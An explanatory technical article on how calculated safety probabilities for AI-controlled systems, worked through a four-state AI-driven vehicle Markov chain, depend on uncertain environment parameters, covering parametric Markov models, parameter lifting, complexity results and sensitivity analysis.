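# How Quantitative AI Safety Claims Depend on Uncertain Environment Parameters

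## How a safety probability is calculated from a model of the environment

A quantitative safety claim states how likely a system is to cause a particular harm over some period of use. For automated driving, the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 suggests one fatality per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for market introduction. For general-purpose AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative requirement that the chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more stay below one in ten million per year.

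Counting accidents is a poor way to establish probabilities this small. A manufacturer would have to log far more trial driving than is practical before launch, as Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. Analysts therefore calculate the probability from a model of the system and its surroundings. Some of the model's inputs are environment parameters, which are numbers that describe the world around the AI system, such as how often a pedestrian steps into the road. These numbers are often poorly known. The calculation still produces a single probability, which can be several times too low even when the arithmetic is correct.

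A calculated safety probability is usually one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a standard definition under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Buhl and colleagues call that last condition the scope of the case and list it alongside the objectives, arguments and evidence. Some safety cases include no calculated probability, but any that is included holds only for the environment that the analyst modelled.

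### Markov chains, policies and reachability

The simplest model for this purpose is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. In each state, an agent picks an action, which sets the probabilities of what comes next. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software that analyses such models, uses a children's board game as its example. The players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The roll of a die is random, but when it shows a basket, the player chooses any fruit still on the trees.

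A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain because no choices remain; Volk and colleagues define a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state. An AI controller whose software is finished and frozen can be treated as the policy, so an analyst can assess its safety by examining the resulting Markov chain.

The reachability probability is the probability that a run of the model ever enters a given set of states, here the unsafe ones. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) sets out the standard way to calculate it, with one equation per state. An unsafe state gets the value 1, and a state from which no path leads to an unsafe one gets 0. Every other state gets the average of the values of its possible successors, weighted by the probability of moving to each. Solving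 the equations together gives the probability for the starting state. The full orchard game has around 22,500 states, so its equations are solved with software, but a model with four states needs only a few lines of algebra.

### An AI-driven vehicle

In a simple example, a vehicle controlled by an AI system is always in one of four states: driving normally, facing a hazard, in a collision, or parked at its destination. In each step of normal driving, a hazard appears with probability p, the trip ends safely with probability d, and otherwise the vehicle keeps driving normally. When the vehicle faces a hazard, the AI system fails with probability q, which causes a collision. Otherwise, the vehicle returns to normal driving. Once the vehicle has collided or parked, it stays in that state.

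| Input | Meaning | Baseline value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that a hazard appears in a step | 0.001 | The world |
| d | Probability that the trip ends safely in a step | 0.01 | The world (how long trips are) |
| q | Probability that the controller fails a hazard | 0.001 | The controller |

Let x be the probability that a vehicle now driving normally ever has a collision, and let h be the same probability for a vehicle now facing a hazard. The rule of weighted averages gives one equation for each:

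h = q + (1 − q)x

x = ph + (1 − p − d)x

The safe arrival contributes nothing to the second equation, because a parked vehicle has a collision probability of 0. Putting the first equation into the second gives

x = pq + p(1 − q)x + (1 − p − d)x

On the right-hand side, the terms containing x add up to (1 − d − pq)x. Moving them to the left leaves (pq + d)x = pq, and so

**x = pq/(pq + d)**

A trip ends in either a collision or a safe arrival. From normal driving, a collision comes next with weight pq and a safe arrival with weight d, while every other outcome leads back to normal driving. The collision probability is therefore the share of endings that are collisions, or pq divided by pq + d. If d were zero, the vehicle would never arrive safely, so any chance of failure would make the collision probability 1.

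At the baseline values, pq is 0.000001 and x is 0.000001/0.010001, or about 1 in 10,000 per trip. A rough check gives the same figure. Trips last about 100 steps on average, so the vehicle meets about 0.1 hazards per trip, and it fails on one hazard in a thousand.

The example has no actions because the controller is already fixed. It would become an MDP if the vehicle could either brake or swerve at a hazard, with a different failure probability for each. A controller that always brakes would turn this MDP back into the chain above, with q replaced by the failure probability of braking.

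Real analyses are larger, but many have the same structure. Popov and colleagues also treat a road hazard as external to the vehicle and as leading to an accident only if the vehicle fails to respond properly. They distinguish eight driving situations, according to whether the vehicle is at an intersection, is moving fast and has to brake. Their model also never leaves the accident state once it enters it. The product pq has a counterpart in ISO 21448, an international standard for driving functions that can cause harm without any malfunction. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) take a formula from this standard in which the rate of hazardous behaviour equals the frequency of a triggering condition times the probability of misbehaviour once the trigger is present. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety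 Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a fuller version, which also multiplies by the severity of the crash and adds up the results over all the scenarios a vehicle may meet.

### Which inputs belong to the controller

The table lists q as a property of the controller, which is accurate enough for the example. In practice, q also depends on the environment, because a controller fails more often on some hazards than on others and the environment determines which hazards occur.

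*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) gives a simulated example of how much the calculated probability can change. A robot follows a path while a second robot sometimes appears nearby, and a neural network predicts whether the two will collide. On the first set of data, the network recognised 95.24% of the real collision courses. Using that error rate, the model gave a 93.51% probability of finishing a move safely, above the required 90%. Fan and Lin then evaluated the same network on data from a later period of operation, when the inputs had shifted away from those in training, and it recognised only 7.69%. With the same controller settings, the calculated probability of safety fell to 78.78%. The unrepaired system's safety averaged 78.6% and 82.5% in two longer simulated experiments, so the drop was not limited to one calculation.

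A more careful definition of q is therefore the probability that this controller fails on the mix of hazards this environment produces. The vehicle example keeps q constant when p changes, which isolates the effect of p. This probably underestimates the risk as p rises, since a place with more hazards may well have harder ones too.

### Chance, ignorance and the wrong model

Uncertainty here can be aleatory, meaning chance within the modelled process, or epistemic, meaning lack of knowledge about the process. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) illustrate both with a car in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. There is aleatory uncertainty in the car's speed because the same force applied twice will not produce exactly the same speed, owing to small effects that nobody can track. If the owner knows only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, the uncertainty about its weight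 is epistemic, and a better scale would reduce it.

In the vehicle example, even if p were known to be exactly 0.001, nobody could say whether the next step would bring a hazard. The Markov chain fully accounts for this randomness, but it does not represent uncertainty about the value of p, such as whether it is 0.001 or 0.005. The result of 1 in 10,000 therefore does not reflect any doubt about the model's inputs.

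Each baseline value is a point estimate, a single best value without a range. The standard theory treats such values as exact. Jansen and colleagues call this assumption "often too severe", and Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, likewise consider exact knowledge of the probabilities unattainable in many practical settings. In applied work, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models a vehicle's missed detections with a Markov chain whose rates are known in advance, but acknowledges that the real rates may vary with weather, traffic and lighting.

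Popov and colleagues took most of their inputs from recordings of human driving, and some of the resulting estimates rest on far more data than others. The recordings contained 2,870 cases of a vehicle going from fast, free driving into fast braking, but only two cases of the corresponding change at intersections. The model used point estimates for both rates. Seven of the 56 possible transitions never occurred in the data. Other inputs, such as the rate at which a hazard turns into an accident, "might be impossible to measure accurately", and the researchers describe reliable estimation of the required parameters as an open question.

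The model itself may be wrong even if p, d and q are measured accurately. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right states, transitions and dependencies. For example, hazards may come in clusters, as when one child runs into the road after another, and a chain with a constant p cannot represent this. The same problem arises in medicine. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* deals with models in which coronary artery disease could be a single state or separate states for high-risk and low-risk patients.

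NUREG-1855 (2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments, makes a similar division. It separates parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty, where experts have several defensible ways to represent something, and from completeness uncertainty, where the analysis leaves out a source of risk. Model and completeness uncertainty together correspond to structural uncertainty. The guidance acknowledges that a wrong parameter and a wrong model can be hard to tell apart, but it treats them differently. Analysts have mature methods for putting probability distributions on parameter values, and usually handle the other two types of uncertainty less formally.

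### The same vehicle on a different road

Suppose now that p is 0.005 instead of 0.001. Perhaps the operator has moved the vehicle from a quiet suburb to a busy city centre. Or perhaps it has not moved at all, and the first estimate was simply too low. Then pq is 0.000005, and

x = 0.000005/0.010005 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. The hazard rate is five times as large and so, very nearly, is the collision probability. Over a million trips, the expected number of collisions rises from about 100 to about 500. The increase is almost proportional because pq is tiny beside d, so the denominator hardly changes.

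The AI system is the same in both cases, and a test of how it handles hazards would give q = 0.001 both times. But a claim of fewer than one collision in 5,000 trips would be true at the first value of p and false at the second. A reader also can't tell from the final figure alone whether it reflects more hazardous roads or a worse controller, because a controller five times as likely to fail would also produce 1 in 2,000 on the original roads.

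An error of this size in p is plausible. According to the NRC guidance, the events that matter in a risk model tend to be rare, so data on them are scarce. Conditions also change after the measurements end. Popov and colleagues expect driving habits to differ between regions and over time, partly because automated vehicles will alter the traffic.

Anyone who relies on the figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore has reason to ask how far p could be from 0.001, and how large the error could grow before the vehicle no longer met its target. It would also help to know whether an error in p affects the figure more than the same error in q or d, and what happens when several inputs are wrong at once. If p is known only to lie between two values, it is not obvious what should replace the single number.

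## The safety probability as a function of unknown parameters

The formula x = pq/(pq + d) gives the vehicle's collision probability for any values of p, q and d. An analyst who doubts the hazard rate can put a different one into the formula, or solve it for the highest rate at which the vehicle still meets its target. Since 2004, researchers have developed methods that do the same for larger models, some with millions of states.

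### Parametric Markov chains and MDPs

These methods work on parametric Markov chains, which are Markov chains whose probabilities are formulas in unknown parameters. Jansen and colleagues define such a chain by four components:

- S, a finite set of states
- a starting state, which belongs to S
- X, a finite set of parameters
- P, a function that assigns to each pair of states a polynomial in the parameters, which gives the probability of moving from one to the other

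In the vehicle example, X contains p, d and q, the vehicle starts in normal driving, and P is the following table.

| From | To driving | To hazard | To collision | To parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 − p − d | p | 0 | d |
| Hazard | 1 − q | 0 | q | 0 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing a number for each parameter turns the parametric chain into an ordinary one, so one parametric chain represents infinitely many ordinary chains. The numbers must produce valid probabilities, which here means that none of them can be negative and neither q nor p + d can exceed 1.

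A parametric MDP also has a finite set of actions, and P assigns a polynomial to each combination of state, action and next state. For instance, if the vehicle can brake or swerve at a hazard, each action can have its own unknown failure probability.

When a model includes actions, the safety probability depends on whether the agent knows the parameter values when it acts. Suppose that braking fails with probability r and swerving with probability 0.002 − r, where r lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015 depending on the road surface. A vehicle that knows r can always pick an action that fails at most once in 1,000 hazards. A vehicle that does not know r may fail 1.5 times in 1,000, whether it always brakes or always swerves. Jansen and colleagues note that the usual methods let the policy differ from one parameter value to the next. Finding one policy that works for all values is harder, and the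 best such policy may have to depend on past states. This difficulty does not arise if the controller is frozen, because the model is then a parametric chain.

### Eliminating states

We found x in the previous section by solving two equations. State elimination gives the same formula by removing states from the chain one at a time. It uses two operations: replacing a route through a state with a direct transition, and removing a loop from a state to itself.

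For the vehicle, the analyst first removes the hazard state. The vehicle enters this state only from normal driving, so two direct transitions from normal driving can replace it. One leads to collision with probability pq, and the other returns to normal driving with probability p(1 − q).

Normal driving already had a loop with probability 1 − p − d. Adding the new one gives

1 − p − d + p(1 − q) = 1 − d − pq

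If pq + d is above zero, the vehicle cannot go round this loop forever, so the analyst can delete the loop and scale up the other probabilities to add up to 1 by dividing each by pq + d, which is one minus the loop probability. Two transitions remain, one to collision with probability pq/(pq + d) and one to the parked state with probability d/(pq + d).

The same procedure gives a ratio of polynomials for any parametric chain, because each step turns ratios of polynomials into ratios of polynomials. Adding a shortcut requires only multiplication and addition, and removing a loop requires a division. A chain without loops needs no division, so its formula is a polynomial.

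The formula can fail when a transition's probability is 0. If d is 0, a collision is certain for any positive pq. But if q is also 0, the collision probability drops to 0, while the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Many methods avoid such jumps by accepting only graph-preserving parameter values, which keep the probability of every transition in the model above 0.

Daws proposed state elimination for parametric chains in 2004, adapting a standard way of turning a finite automaton into a regular expression. The specialised tools PARAM (2010) and PROPhESY (2015) use it, as does the general model checker PRISM. Storm, described in the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, also analyses parametric models and now includes newer methods. Programs use rules of thumb to choose the order in which they remove states, which can greatly affect the size of the formula.

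### Which parameter values are safe

Suppose the vehicle must have at most one collision in 5,000 trips, so that x may not exceed 0.0002. The weakest question is whether any parameter value meets this limit, which Jansen and colleagues call feasibility. The baseline values do. This is useful to designers who can choose the parameters, but knowing that a safe hazard rate exists is of little use to an operator who cannot choose the road conditions.

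Region verification is closer to what a safety case needs. It asks whether every value in a given region is safe, where a region is usually a range for each parameter. Partitioning goes further and divides the whole parameter space into safe and unsafe parts. For the vehicle, the formula settles both. The limit requires

pq ≤ 0.0002(pq + d)

Collecting the terms in pq gives 0.9998pq ≤ 0.0002d, and so

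**pq ≤ 0.00020004d**

When d is 0.01, the product pq must not exceed about 0.000002, twice its baseline value. On a graph of p against q, this boundary is a hyperbola, and the safe values lie below it.

| Hazard probability p | Largest safe failure probability q |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0040 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| 0.002 | 0.0010 |
| 0.005 | 0.0004 |

On the busier road, where p is 0.005, the controller would have to fail on no more than one hazard in 2,500, whereas it now fails on one in 1,000.

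If the operator knows only that p lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015 and q between 0.0005 and 0.0013, the largest possible product is 0.00000195, so the whole region is safe. If p could be as high as 0.002, the largest product would be 0.0000026, and the region would contain both safe and unsafe values. The operator then couldn't tell whether the true product is within the limit without measuring p or q more precisely.

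For larger models, software usually approximates the boundary with many small rectangles, each entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and stops when they cover a chosen share of the parameter space, often 95%. This share measures area, not the probability that the true values lie in a classified rectangle. Calculating that probability would require a distribution over the parameters. The unclassified area lies along the boundary, so a system that only just meets its target is the most likely to fall inside it.

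### Why exact formulas become too large

Jansen and colleagues describe a small chain whose formula grows exponentially. A run passes through n stages in order, and at stage i it drops out with probability r<sub>i</sub>. The probability of completing every stage is

(1 − r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − r<sub>n</sub>)

Multiplying out the brackets for three stages gives eight terms:

1 − r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>3</sub> + r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>3</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>r<sub>3</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>r<sub>3</sub>

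Each further stage doubles the number of terms, so the formula for 30 stages has more than a billion terms, although the chain has only 32 states. The bracketed version stays short in this case, and some programs save space by storing formulas in factored form. Factoring does not solve the problem in general, because the time needed to calculate an exact formula grows exponentially with the number of parameters, though only polynomially with the number of states.

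Exact formulas are still practical for some large models. Jansen and colleagues report a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula took about 90 seconds to compute and had 4,640 terms. But the formula then has to be checked over a whole region of parameter values, and exact solvers can rarely do this for more than a few parameters.

### Parameter lifting

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) introduced parameter lifting, which checks a region without calculating the formula. The method gives each state its own copy of every parameter it uses, then considers only the highest and lowest value of each copy.

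An example used by both Quatmann and colleagues and the later survey shows the steps. A run starts by moving to state A with probability v, and otherwise to state B. From A, it moves to B with probability w and otherwise enters an unsafe state. From B, it moves to A with probability w and otherwise ends safely. The parameter v lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and w lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A high w reduces the danger at A but increases it at B, so the worst value of w is not obvious.

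Parameter lifting replaces w with two separate parameters, one at A and one at B. The worst case is now easy to find: w is 0.4 at A, where a low value is dangerous, and 0.7 at B, where a high value is. If a and b are the probabilities of reaching the unsafe state from A and B, then

a = 0.6 + 0.4b and b = 0.7a

which gives a ≈ 0.833 and b ≈ 0.583. With v at its worst value of 0.8, the probability from the start is 0.8a + 0.2b, or about 0.783. Every value in the region therefore meets a limit of 0.8. The bound is cautious, since w cannot really be 0.4 and 0.7 at once, and the true maximum is about 0.63.

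Quatmann and colleagues proved that when a parameter occurs in only one state, checking its extreme values is enough to find the maximum reachability probability. The probability is then a ratio of two linear functions of the parameter, which either never falls or never rises over the allowed range, so its maximum is at one end. The proof requires a rectangular, graph-preserving region and polynomials in which no parameter has a power above 1.

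Choosing between two extreme parameter values in each state is like choosing between two actions, so the lifted model is an ordinary MDP that standard software can solve. Lifting a parametric MDP produces a game between the agent, which picks the actions, and an imagined opponent called nature, which picks the parameter values.

If the limit in the example were 0.72, the bound of 0.783 would be inconclusive. The program would then split the region and check each part. For w between 0.4 and 0.55 the bound falls to 0.70, and for w between 0.55 and 0.7 it is 0.69. Both are below 0.72, so the two further checks would prove that the whole region is safe.

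Quatmann and colleagues tested the method on published models, with a one-hour time limit and a target of classifying 95% of the parameter space. Some of their results show what limits it:

| Model | States | Parameters | Regions checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity protocol (chain) | 8.4 million | 2 | 116 | 31 minutes |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle (MDP) | 1.3 million | 2 | 37 | 27 minutes |
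| Semi-autonomous vehicle (MDP) | 379 | 2 | 162 | Under 1 second |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle (MDP) | 379 | 4 | 621,175 | 16 minutes |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle (MDP) | 1,850 | 4 | Not finished | Over 1 hour |

The method also handled a version of the anonymity protocol with 45.4 million states, but only after the software merged equivalent states and reduced the model to 120 states. Extra parameters were a much bigger problem than extra states. On the smallest vehicle model, going from two parameters to four multiplied the number of regions by almost 4,000.

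The comparison also exposed a reliability problem in the older tools PARAM and PRISM. Their region checks relied on a rule of thumb that does not guarantee a correct answer, and PRISM's fastest configuration gave wrong answers on several models. Such an error could put a false guarantee into a safety case.

Later work has relaxed some of the limits. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) allows any polynomial as a transition probability and allows regions in which some transitions disappear, so an analyst could include q = 0 in the vehicle example. It also combines related uses of the same parameter before making the copies. On one model with 100 parameters, the software with this change needed only one region and two seconds, while without it the software ran out of time with only five parameters. Gains this large depend on the structure of the model. *Verification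 of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends lifting to models with random waiting times and a deadline. This suits safety targets stated per hour or per year, although dividing time into steps adds further approximation error.

### How hard the problem is in general

*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) established how hard these questions can be in the worst case. Its main results concern finding a parameter value that meets a limit in a simple model, one where every probability is a constant, a parameter, or one minus a parameter.

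| Model and limit | Fixed number of parameters | Any number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, limit of the form ≤ or ≥ | Polynomial time | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| Chain, limit of the form < or > | Polynomial time | At least NP-hard |
| MDP, limit must hold under every policy | In NP | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| MDP, some policy must meet a limit of the form ≤ or ≥ | In NP | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

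A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take a long time. The existential theory of the reals covers problems that ask whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. "Complete" means the parameter search is as hard as any problem in this class, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.

*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier version from 2019, warns that the NP result does not carry over straightforwardly to MDPs that are not simple. Whether the limit is strict also affects region verification, because proving that every value is safe means proving that no unsafe value exists. To verify x < 0.0002 throughout a region, an analyst must rule out x ≥ 0.0002, so the completeness result for chains applies. To verify x ≤ 0.0002, the analyst must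 rule out x > 0.0002, for which Junges and colleagues proved only NP-hardness. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the exact complexity of that case as an open problem. It also extends the analysis to groups of agents with limited memory, where the upper bounds again rise sharply when the number of parameters is not fixed.

These are worst-case results, and many practical models are much easier to analyze. But they suggest that an analyst with a large model should first try to reduce the number of uncertain parameters, for example by measuring some of them well enough to treat them as known.

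### When a parameter works in only one direction

Region verification takes much less computation if the analyst knows that raising a parameter can only increase the risk, or can only reduce it. The reachability probability is then monotonic in that parameter. In the vehicle example, x never falls as p or q rises and never rises as d rises. The worst case in any region is therefore the corner with the highest p and q and the lowest d, and one ordinary Markov chain calculation there shows whether the whole region is safe. A region with 20 parameters has more than a million corners, but only one needs checking if the probability is monotonic in every parameter and the directions are known.

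An analyst can sometimes establish the direction of a parameter's effect on safety without a formula. For example, a vehicle facing a hazard is at least as likely to have a collision as one driving normally. Raising p moves probability from normal driving to the hazard state, so it cannot make the vehicle safer.

Other models are not monotonic in every parameter. In the lifting example, the probability of reaching the unsafe state is (v + (1 − v)w)/(1 + w). Raising w lowers this probability when v is above one half and raises it when v is below one half, so no single value of w is worst throughout the region. Deciding whether a parameter is monotonic is a hard problem in general. Jansen and colleagues describe quicker checks that examine the structure of the chain, but these can miss cases and are not always worth the time they take.

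### Models with continuous states

State elimination and parameter lifting both need a finite set of states. A real vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so an analyst has to divide them into cells before using either method. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, September 2026) presents a method that works directly on continuous states and actions.

The method first makes the parameters part of the state. A state then includes, for example, the vehicle's position and the hazard rate, which stays the same throughout the run. This turns the parametric MDP into an ordinary MDP with a larger state space, so existing proof techniques apply.

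The proof itself is a function V that assigns a number to every state and parameter value. To show that the collision probability is at most 0.0002, V must meet four conditions for every parameter value in the region:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 5,000 in every collision state.
- While V is no higher than 5,000, its average value after the next step is no higher than its present value.

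A supermartingale is a quantity that does not rise on average, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of ever reaching $5,000, since a higher chance would bring the average outcome above $1. Similarly, a system that starts with V at 1 or below has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching a collision.

For the four-state vehicle, multiplying the collision probability from each state by 5,000 gives a suitable V. At the baseline values, V is about 0.5 in normal driving, 5.5 at a hazard, 5,000 after a collision and 0 when parked. In a continuous model, the exact probabilities usually cannot be computed, but any function that meets the conditions is a valid proof, even if it greatly overstates the risk.

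Mallik and Žikelić's program looks for V among polynomials up to a chosen degree, and splits the parameter region if it finds none. A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, because a more complicated function might have worked. The researchers tested the program on random walks along a line, with one or two unknown parameters. In one one-parameter version, neither of the two solvers they tried could classify 87.5% of the parameter range within 15 minutes. A driving model would need many more variables than a position on a line, so the method is far from practical use on a vehicle.

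## Which parameters change the result most

An operator with a limited budget for measurement has to decide whether to study the hazard rate p, the controller's failure probability q or the arrival probability d. A natural starting point is the partial derivative of x with respect to each parameter, which is the rate at which the collision probability changes when that parameter changes and the others stay fixed. For the hazard rate,

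∂x/∂p = qd/(pq + d)²

At the baseline values, the derivative of x with respect to p is about 0.1, so raising p by 0.0001 raises x by about 0.00001. The derivative with respect to q is also about 0.1. The derivative with respect to d is about −0.01, and it is negative because a higher arrival probability means shorter trips.

On these figures d seems to matter only a tenth as much as p. But d is also ten times as large as p, so adding 0.0001 to it is a much smaller proportional change. Relative sensitivity allows for this. It is the percentage change in x for a 1% change in a parameter, and multiplying the derivative by p/x gives it:

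**(p/x)(∂x/∂p) = d/(pq + d)**

The result is the same for q, and the same with a minus sign for d. At baseline the three values are 0.9999, 0.9999 and −0.9999, so a 1% error in any one of these inputs changes the collision probability by almost exactly 1%.

The effects of small errors in several inputs roughly add up. If p and q are 10% higher than the analyst thought and d is 10% lower, the sensitivities predict a 30% higher risk, and the formula gives 34%. The vehicle's limit of one collision in 5,000 trips is twice its baseline risk, but the risk would reach that limit if p and q were each 26% higher and d were 21% lower.

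### Derivatives in large models

A large model may have no manageable formula to differentiate, but an analyst can differentiate its equations instead. Writing x′ and h′ for the derivatives of x and h with respect to p, the vehicle's two equations become

h′ = (1 − q)x′

x′ = (h − x) + ph′ + (1 − p − d)x′

The coefficients of the unknowns are the same as before, and only the constant terms differ. The analyst solves the original equations for h and x, puts h − x into the new ones and solves again. The answer is

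x′ = (h − x)/(pq + d)

Here h − x, about 0.001, is the extra danger of facing a hazard rather than driving normally. Dividing by pq + d multiplies it by about 100, the average number of steps a trip spends in normal driving. A transition probability therefore has a large derivative when runs often visit the state where the transition starts and the possible next states differ greatly in danger.

*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to models with up to 1.28 million states. The method solves one extra linear system for each parameter, with one unknown per state. For a model of that size with 1,000 parameters, solving the original equations took 15 minutes, and calculating all 1,000 derivatives would have taken about ten hours. The paper therefore introduces an optimisation problem that identifies the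 parameters with the largest derivatives without calculating the rest. This found the parameter with the largest derivative, and the value of that derivative, in 26 minutes.

Parameter lifting can usually handle far fewer parameters than methods based on derivatives, but its results hold for every value in a region, while a derivative describes the model only at a single point.

The linear systems still require the computer to store every state. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) avoids this by estimating derivatives from simulated runs. To estimate ∂x/∂p for the vehicle, the program would add 1/p to a running total each time a hazard appears and subtract 1/(1 − p − d) each time normal driving continues. It would keep the total if the run ended in a collision and replace it with zero otherwise. The average of these totals over many runs estimates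 the derivative.

On artificial test models, 100,000 runs gave derivatives within about 5% of the exact values, and the running time depended on the length of a run rather than the number of states. The method would work less well for rare accidents, because at the vehicle's baseline values, 100,000 simulated trips would contain about ten collisions, and all the other trips would contribute zero to the estimate.

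### Sensitivity multiplied by ignorance

A derivative does not reflect how well anyone knows the parameter. Badings and colleagues show why this matters with a simulated vehicle that delivers a package across a grid with five types of terrain. On each type, the vehicle has some probability of slipping and staying where it is for that step. Using slip probabilities estimated from samples, the model gave an expected travel time of 25.51 steps, but the true figure was 21.62. To correct the estimate, the researchers had to choose which terrain to sample again.

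| Terrain | True slip probability | Estimate | Samples | Derivative of travel time | Effect of one more sample on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 4 has the largest derivative. The last column comes from a second model, which replaces each estimate with a range that narrows with more samples, then calculates an upper bound on the travel time. One more sample of terrain 1 should lower this bound by 2.74 steps, about 39 times as much as one more sample of terrain 4.

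Most of the difference comes from the sample sizes. Under the formula used in the experiments, the width of a range is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The thirteenth sample of terrain 1 therefore narrows that terrain's range about 11 times as much as the sixty-first sample of terrain 4 narrows its range. The rest of the difference arises because the upper bound uses the worst value in each range, about 0.85 for terrain 1 and 0.69 for terrain 4. A vehicle that slips with probability v needs 1/(1 − v) steps on average to leave a cell, and this number climbs steeply as v approaches 1. At the worst values, the travel time is about 3.6 times as sensitive to terrain 1 as to terrain 4, and multiplying 3.6 by 11 gives the overall difference of roughly 40 times.

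More samples of terrain 1 would also have addressed the main cause of the error. The derivatives imply that the route has four cells of terrain 1 and five of terrain 4. Overestimating the slip probability on terrain 1 added about 2.7 steps to the calculated time, more than two-thirds of the error, while the error in the terrain 4 estimate added about 0.6. The estimate for terrain 3 was also poor, but it had no effect because the route never crosses that terrain.

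A parameter's contribution to the uncertainty in the result is roughly the result's sensitivity to it multiplied by the uncertainty in the parameter itself. In the four-state vehicle example, the three relative sensitivities are equal in size, so the parameters' ranking depends only on how uncertain each one is. If p could be wrong by 50% and q by only 10%, the operator should measure p.

Real data can differ much more than this. A rate estimated from n events has a typical percentage error of about 100/√n. In the driving data of Popov and colleagues, the error is roughly 2% for the transition seen 2,870 times and 70% for the one seen twice. The rare transition would dominate the uncertainty unless its relative sensitivity were nearly 40 times smaller.

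Badings and colleagues also tested whether derivatives could guide a long series of measurements, using a grid with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. They started with 100 samples of each parameter, then repeatedly chose one parameter to sample further. Choosing the parameter with the greatest effect on the bound moved the bound towards the true answer faster than choosing the one with the widest range, sampling all parameters evenly, or weighting each range by how often the vehicle was expected to need that parameter.

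The grid test favoured this approach somewhat, because ten of the terrain types covered half the grid. In both tests, the program could also sample any parameter at any time. An operator cannot make a rare road hazard occur on demand, so p may stay uncertain even when it is the parameter most worth measuring.

### Parameters that interact

Suppose the vehicle's controller fails on one hazard in 1,000 in clear weather. Let f be the share of hazards that occur in fog, and let g be the extra probability of failure in fog. Then

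q = 0.001 + fg

The analyst's best guess is that the route has no fog and that fog would not affect the controller anyway, so f and g are both 0. This makes both derivatives 0 as well. Raising only f or only g to 0.1 leaves q unchanged, so an analyst who tries each change separately will conclude that neither parameter matters. But if both are 0.1, q is 0.011 and the collision probability rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 900.

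Two inputs interact when the effect of changing them together differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) lists using local methods, such as derivatives, on nonlinear models as a frequent pitfall. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed highly cited work across several disciplines and found that many analyses explored too little of the range of possible inputs. It calculates that with ten inputs, changing one at a time leaves over 99.75% of the input space unexplored.

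Global measures vary all the inputs together. They require a probability distribution over the inputs, which in turn gives a distribution of the output Y, here the collision probability. The best-known global measures are Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of Y. The first-order index of input i is

**S<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>])/Var(Y)**

where E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>] is the average output when input i has a known value. The index is the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning that value. The total index also counts interactions. It equals 1 minus the share that the analyst could expect to remove by learning every input except i.

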